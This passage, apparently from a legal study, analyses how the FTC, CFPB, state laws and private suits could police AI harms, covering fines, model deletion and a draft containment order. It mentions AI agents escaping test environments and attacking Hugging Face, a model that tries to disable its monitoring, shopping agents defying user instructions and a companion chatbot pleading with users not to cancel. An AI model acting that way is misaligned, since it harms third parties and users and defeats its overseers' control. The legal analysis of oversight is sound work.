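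The FTC should lose if it relies on the risk of catastrophe alone and asks a court to stop a company from building more capable models. The court would have to read "likely" generously and accept an estimate of a probability on which experts disagree by several orders of magnitude. The FTC would also need a clearer grant of power than Section 5 contains. The doctrine from *West Virginia v. EPA* restricts federal agencies, so it does not block California's public nuisance claim.

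A model that has never escaped falls between these two cases. Suppose a developer's own tests show that its model often tries to disable its monitoring but has not yet succeeded. Because no injury has occurred, a judge like Donato might dismiss the case as speculative. The FTC would have to show that the attempts are frequent enough and the defenses weak enough that one will soon succeed, and that the result would hurt people outside the company. It would not also have to prove that the model could cause a global catastrophe.

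## Who applies the test and what they can order

If the FTC proved that a developer had tested its agents carelessly, a court could order the company to stop. The court usually could not fine the company for a first violation, and since 2021 courts have often been unable to order refunds either. Other agencies and the states apply the same test or similar ones but have different powers, so the consequences for an AI company depend on who brings the case as well as on what the company did.

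### Whether settlements make law

The FTC has taken almost no AI case to a final ruling. In March 2026, TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026) counted thirteen consumer protection cases involving AI on the agency's website, and none seemed to have ended in a decision on the merits by a court, the commissioners or an administrative law judge. Companies therefore learn what the FTC considers unfair mostly from consent orders.

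The law professors Solove and Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that this is less of a problem than it sounds. In a common law system, judges make rules gradually, with each case building on earlier ones. Solove and Hartzog called the FTC's privacy settlements "functionally equivalent" to a body of common law. Companies study the settlements to guide their own practices, and some of the standards in them are now specific enough to resemble rules.

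That describes company lawyers well. A lawyer whose client wants facial recognition in its stores will read the Rite Aid complaint and advise the client to test for false matches. The advice would be the same if a judge had approved the FTC's theory.

Justin Hurwitz, another law professor, replied in 2016 that the process lacks what makes common law trustworthy, above all independent judges who hear both sides. The FTC chooses the defendant, writes the allegations and negotiates with a company that usually wants the matter to end. Rybnicek and Wright argued in *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2014) that the case-by-case method had failed and that the agency should issue formal guidelines, although their main subject was unfair competition. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* warned against rigid theories of harm and urged the FTC to move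 toward "a true common law approach".

Companies often settle for reasons that have little to do with the merits. An order with no fine and no admission of wrongdoing is a small burden compared with fighting the case. LabMD fought the FTC and won in 2018, but it had stopped testing samples four years earlier.

The critics are right that a consent order does not bind other companies. The FTC can seek fines from a company that knowingly does something the agency has already held unlawful in a case against another company, but Congress excluded consent orders from this power. In Wyndham, the Third Circuit said that consent orders were "of little use" to a company trying to understand its duties, because they admit no liability. It found the FTC's complaints more helpful, since they list the practices that the agency objects to. Rite Aid's settlement therefore does not bind another retailer,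 but the complaint would make it harder for that retailer to say it had no warning.

A settlement is also easier to undo than a court ruling. Two FTC commissioners set aside the Rytr settlement order in 2025, but they have no power to overturn the Ninth Circuit's ruling against Qchex.

### Fines and refunds

The FTC can bring a case before its own judges, which may lead to an order to stop the practice, or it can ask a federal court for an injunction under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. The agency's own orders typically last twenty years. A company can later be fined if it breaks the order. Companies can also be fined for knowingly breaking an FTC rule or for violating one of several statutes that carry their own penalties. In 2025 the maximum fine was $53,088 per violation.

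Fines for breaking an order can be very large. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated a 2012 consent order. *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge* (2019), an essay by Hoofnagle, Hartzog and Solove, reports that even some people who doubted the FTC's ability to control large technology companies praised parts of the settlement, while others thought the fine trivial compared with Facebook's profits.

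The fine for an unfair practice depends heavily on whether the company is already under an order forbidding it. Suppose a shopping agent makes 5,000 bookings a month that violate its users' instructions. The first time the FTC proves this is unfair, the fine is zero. If the company is already under an order that forbids such bookings, the maximum fine for a single month is about $265 million. A judge would surely impose much less, but the threat of a large fine can still deter repeat violations, though not a first violation, even a disastrous one.

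For about forty years, courts read Section 13(b) as allowing the FTC to ask them to make companies give money back. The owners of Qchex, for example, had to give up about $535,000 in revenue. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Scott Tucker's companies had made payday loans whose real terms were hidden in the small print, and a lower court had ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously reversed that award. They reasoned that Section 13(b) mentions only an injunction, which is about future conduct. Congress had provided for refunds elsewhere in the Act, with conditions that the FTC was avoiding.

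Section 19 sets those conditions. Unless the company has broken a rule, the FTC must first win a final order in its own proceedings, then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". A three-year time limit also applies.

This is a serious obstacle in AI cases. Congress left intent out of the definition of an unfair practice, but the FTC must show something close to it to recover money. The company whose billing software overcharged five million subscribers by two dollars each acted unfairly even if the error was accidental. But an honest mistake is not dishonest or fraudulent, at least until the company discovers it and keeps the money. The FTC could make the company fix its software and still fail to recover the $10 million. An agent's break-in at another company raises the same difficulty, since poor containment is careless rather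 than dishonest.

The House of Representatives voted in 2021 to restore the old power, but the Senate did not act.

The FTC usually gets around the problem by adding a claim under another statute. Mufarrige gave several examples in his March 2026 speech. The Amazon Prime case relied on the federal law on online subscriptions. Greystar, a large landlord accused of hiding fees, agreed to pay $24 million, and Walmart agreed to a $100 million judgment over its promises to delivery drivers. The Greystar and Walmart cases both included claims under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a banking law that also forbids using false statements to obtain people's financial details.

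An AI company that charges cards or collects children's data can face claims of this kind, but one whose agent harms a stranger usually can't. The FTC therefore has the least power to obtain money where the unfairness test is most needed.

### Why the FTC rarely writes rules

A rule on AI agents would solve much of this, because the FTC can seek refunds for a violation without proving dishonesty, and fines for a knowing violation. But Congress made such rules hard to write after the agency's ambitious work in the 1970s. The FTC must show that a practice is widespread, publish an advance notice, and offer a hearing at which opponents can cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. EFF points out that the finished rule must also "define with specificity" what is unlawful. Rules made this way have taken more than five years on average.

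The FTC's attempt to make subscriptions easier to cancel shows how rulemaking can go wrong. The agency began work in 2019 and finished the rule in October 2024. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis that the law required. In March 2026 the agency started again by asking for public comment.

At the average pace, a rule on AI agents begun in 2027 would arrive in about 2032. Nobody knows what agents will be doing by then, so it is hard to define the forbidden practice with specificity. Mufarrige says he supports only narrow rules that rest on strong evidence and address a clearly defined market failure. A narrow rule, such as one on confirming large non-refundable purchases, would be much more likely to remain useful.

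### Deleting the model

In some cases the FTC has ordered a company to delete an AI model as well as the data used to build it. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their pictures, and that it kept the pictures of people who had deactivated their accounts. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those pictures and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

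WW, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted similar terms in 2022 over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that the company had collected children's information without proper parental consent. WW agreed to destroy the information and any algorithms built from it, and to pay $1.5 million. The fine was possible because the government brought the case under the federal law on children's privacy.

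If a company has to erase only the data, it keeps what it learned from the data and the violation was worth committing, which is the reason for deleting the model too. Deletion seems fair for a small model trained mostly on pictures that people never agreed to share.

Deleting a model is much harder to justify when it is large and general-purpose. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train, and 1% of its training data came from people who had not consented. Deleting the model would punish the company for the other 99% too, and take a useful product away from its users. The company could also cite AMG and argue that deletion removes a past gain, which an injunction is not supposed to do. The FTC would answer that the company uses the data again every time it runs the model. Everalbum and WW both settled, so neither case tested these arguments. A judge might prefer to set a deadline for replacing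 the model with one trained without the data.

Deletion also does little to correct careless testing. If agents escaped because their test environment was badly built, the next model could escape from it too.

### An order for safer agents

What the FTC needs in such a case is an order about how the company runs its agents. The Eleventh Circuit's decision in LabMD means that the agency can't simply demand a program "reasonably designed" to keep agents under control. After that ruling, the FTC began adding particular measures to its data security orders, such as encryption and a yearly certification by a senior executive. An order for a developer whose agents had escaped their tests might look like this:

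1. The company will not give an agent under test access to the internet unless a named officer has approved, in writing, each outside address it may reach.
2. Whenever an agent has such access, an employee will watch its connections and cut it off within five minutes of any attempt to reach an unapproved address.
3. The company will keep a log of every agent's actions for five years, in a place where no agent has permission to change it.
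4. If an agent enters someone else's computer without permission, the company will tell the owner within 24 hours of discovering it, and the FTC within 72 hours.
5. Every six months, an outside tester will try to escape from the test environment. The company will suspend tests there until the tester has repeated each successful escape attempt and failed.

A judge could enforce most of this from documents, by checking whether the approvals exist and using timestamps to see how long an employee took to cut off an agent. Nobody would need to ask an expert whether the company's program was reasonable.

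A workable definition of "agent" might be software in which a model chooses what code to run or what requests to send over a network. A list of current products would be out of date within a year, and a definition covering any AI system that takes an action would be too broad, because it would include spam filters.

"Access" is harder to define. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an environment meant to isolate them. If the order bans any test on a computer that *can* reach the internet, a company violates it by missing a hidden flaw in the isolation. If the order bans only access the company has *given*, an escape is not a violation. The draft uses the narrower wording and relies on the outside tester to find the flaws, which seems fairer to the company but protects everyone else less.

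Five minutes may also be too long, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face took roughly 24 actions every five minutes, according to California's complaint. An automatic cutoff would be faster. The FTC can reopen an order when circumstances change, and it would certainly need to do so over a twenty-year term.

The draft contains nothing about how the model itself should behave. If no developer knows how to guarantee that agents follow instructions, a court that ordered a company to ensure it would be demanding a result without a way to achieve it. The need for specificity therefore pushes the FTC toward requiring containment, logs and human approval. Those measures would have prevented or shortened many of the 2026 incidents. They would do less to stop a shopping agent that has permission to buy things from buying the wrong ones, so the order would need a separate rule about confirming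 purchases.

### Control of the FTC

The commissioners can later undo even a well-drafted order. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the FTC first acted on this instruction when it reversed its Rytr order.

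At the time, it was uncertain whether a president could insist. The FTC Act let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935. President Trump nevertheless fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies* quotes their termination letters, which said their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities".

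Slaughter sued and lost. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the limit on removal was unconstitutional, and it overruled the 1935 decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority considered the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases and sue in federal court to be executive powers. Because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, the majority concluded that the president must be able to remove the people who use it.

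The FTC typically has five commissioners (BBC, *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*), two of them from the opposing party. It now has two, both Republicans. No party may hold more than three seats, but nothing requires a president to fill the other seats.

The FTC has now adopted its policy on discrimination and its proposal on AI accuracy without a written dissent from inside the agency. This is a loss because dissents have shaped the law of unfairness. Those of Ferguson and Holyoak in the Rytr case became the agency's own position fifteen months later. TechFreedom argues that dissenters expose weak assumptions and show a reviewing court where an agency went wrong.

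The Congressional Research Service says Congress could respond by requiring a minimum number of commissioners for any decision, or a supermajority vote, which could give the minority party a veto if it had seats. Both requirements would also slow the agency. Congress could instead take back some of the FTC's powers, but Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that a president would probably veto such a bill.

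The ruling also lets the next president replace the commissioners and perhaps revive the theories that this FTC has abandoned. A company that relies on the present policy therefore risks that it could change after an election.

### The end of deference

Although the president has gained control over which cases the FTC brings, judges now have more power to interpret the law. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide the best reading for themselves. They give an agency's view weight only as far as they find it persuasive, which EFF notes depends partly on how consistent the agency has been.

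The FTC has reversed its positions on both discrimination and Rytr's review-writing tool, so a judge has little reason to give special weight to its earlier or current views.

Among older rulings, the Third Circuit's cost-benefit approach in Wyndham should hold up better than Judge Wald's ruling on loan terms, because only the latter rested partly on deference to the FTC. The FTC keeps some advantage on facts, since the statute requires appeals courts to accept its findings if evidence supports them. A court might therefore still accept the FTC's finding on how many people an AI product hurt, even if it decides for itself whether that kind of harm counts as an injury.

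### The proposal on AI accuracy

The FTC wrote its proposal on AI accuracy, which relies on deception instead of unfairness, in response to a December 2025 executive order. The order gave the agency 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that change AI outputs, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026). The FTC published the proposal on July 1, more than three months late.

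Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes two limits on the FTC's theory that hidden steering of AI answers is deceptive. The FTC mostly excuses errors caused by the technology's limitations, and a company can protect itself by prominently disclosing its goals. Obeying a state law would not excuse hidden steering. The FTC singled out Colorado's AI law, which it said appears to coerce companies into changing their outputs, and claimed that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had by then repealed its original rules.

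Deception is a convenient basis for this policy, because the FTC would not have to show that a slanted answer injured anyone.

Groups that rarely agree opposed the proposal. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organizations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal in *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026). EFF, in a comment filed with two other groups, argues that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI answers are accurate enough. It warns that a later FTC could use the same power against answers about vaccines or the climate. It also complains that the FTC cited no survey of what users expect, though the agency demands evidence from advertisers.

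The free-market R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) agrees with the FTC that state AI laws are a growing burden, and counts more than 1,800 AI bills pending across the country. But it wants Congress to deal with the state laws, and says Section 5 is "not a blank check for algorithmic speech-policing". Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in a *Public Comment* for the Cato Institute, add that a single regulator is no improvement on many if it is just as burdensome.

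The FTC has declined this kind of task before. In 2004 it refused to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" as false advertising. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) reports that Muris, then chairman, said such a case would require the agency to evaluate the news itself.

The objections seem right for contested subjects, but the FTC can still bring many other cases. It alleged that Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, advertised 98.3% accuracy when its own tests on non-academic writing had found 53.2%. The agency could prove that without deciding what anyone should believe about politics, and EFF supports cases of this kind.

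The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was not final at the end of August 2026, when its Federal Register record still listed no effective date. Even a final version would not bind courts or companies. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) says a policy statement is normally "the least binding form of guidance" from an agency.

### The CFPB's stronger remedies

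The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applies nearly the same definition of "unfair" as the FTC but can seek much more, including refunds, damages and fines for a first violation. The statute set the fines at up to $5,000 a day for an ordinary violation and up to $1 million a day for a knowing one, before adjustments for inflation. If a bank's AI agent repeatedly moved customers' money into the wrong accounts, the CFPB would not need to prove dishonesty to get the money back.

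The CFPB can also act against "abusive" practices, including taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's inability to protect her own interests. This definition is close to Calo's theory of manipulation. If a lender's chatbot offered expensive loans to people at their most desperate moments, the lender might argue that the borrowers could have said no. That argument would help the lender less under this definition than under the unfairness test.

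These powers matter only if the CFPB uses them. In 2025 its new leadership halted much of its work and dropped many of its lawsuits.

### Older and newer tests in the states

Every state has its own law on unfair or deceptive practices, and the FTC Act generally does not override state laws of this kind. TechFreedom notes that courts have long upheld such laws unless they conflict with federal law so directly that the two cannot both stand.

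Some states still use the FTC's 1964 criteria, so a practice can be unfair there because it is oppressive or offends public policy. Connecticut's courts kept the criteria after the FTC replaced them. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2002 that a practice can be unfair if it strongly meets one of the criteria or meets all three to a lesser degree.

This could change the result for the chatbot that humiliates a man about his weight. The FTC would probably lose that case, but Illinois could argue that the product is oppressive. Illinois might still lose. The same 2002 decision rejected a complaint about car leases partly because customers could have gone elsewhere, and the man could similarly have closed the app.

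California courts use at least three definitions of an unfair practice. Some weigh the harm to the victim against the usefulness of the conduct. Others require a link to a policy in a particular law, the approach the California Supreme Court adopted in 1999 for disputes between competitors. A third group applies the FTC's three-part test. The state Supreme Court acknowledged the disagreement in 2020 but did not resolve it.

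The choice of definition could decide the case of the AI companion that pleads with subscribers not to cancel. Under the FTC's test, a visible "cancel" button is a strong defense. A court that weighs harm against usefulness would treat the button as one fact among several, and might give more weight to how the company used what a lonely person confided. A court that requires a link to another law could find one in California's subscription rules. In its suit against OpenAI, the state may likewise have to argue under more than one definition.

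New York banned only deceptive practices until a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 added unfair and abusive ones. The law defines "unfair" in nearly the same three parts as section 45(n), and the attorney general can enforce it whether or not the conduct is aimed at consumers. A company whose servers a rogue agent had attacked would therefore not need to count as a consumer. This removes one of the difficulties the FTC has with rogue agents, but those about likelihood and benefits remain.

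State enforcement also has drawbacks. A national AI company may face several meanings of "unfair" at once, and will tend to follow the strictest. R Street worries that large states could effectively set the rules for everyone. This concern is weaker for a general ban on unfair practices than for detailed rules on how to build a model, because companies in other industries have operated under fifty such bans for decades.

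### What private suits add

Only the FTC can sue under Section 5, but most states let injured people sue under state law, sometimes for double or triple damages. Private plaintiffs don't need an agency's approval, and they may litigate questions that a regulator would settle. For example, the Ninth Circuit's 2012 ruling on avoidable harm came from one man's lawsuit over a credit card fee.

Private plaintiffs' rights are often narrower than the state's. In New York, they can sue over deception, but only the attorney general can enforce the new ban on unfair practices. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, they must have lost money or property, and they can recover only what the company took from them, not damages. If an AI agent read a patient's medical records but she lost no money or property, she would have no claim under that law.

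Many terms of service also make it harder to sue by requiring customers to take disputes to private arbitration one at a time, and the Supreme Court has largely upheld such terms since 2011. Hardly anyone will arbitrate over a two-dollar overcharge. But people who never used the product haven't accepted its terms, so the woman in a fake nude and the man whom the police question after an AI agent's false tip could both go to court. They might do better with an ordinary claim for negligence or invasion of privacy than with one under a consumer law.

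Private suits can also produce too much liability. New York lets a victim of deception recover her actual loss or $50, whichever is greater. A company that misled 300,000 New York subscribers about a two-dollar charge would have taken $600,000 but could owe $15 million in a federal class action. The FTC might recover nothing for the same overcharge, because it must show dishonesty to recover money under Section 19.

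Most private suits that survive the early stages settle, as several over companion chatbots did, so later courts have no ruling from them to follow.
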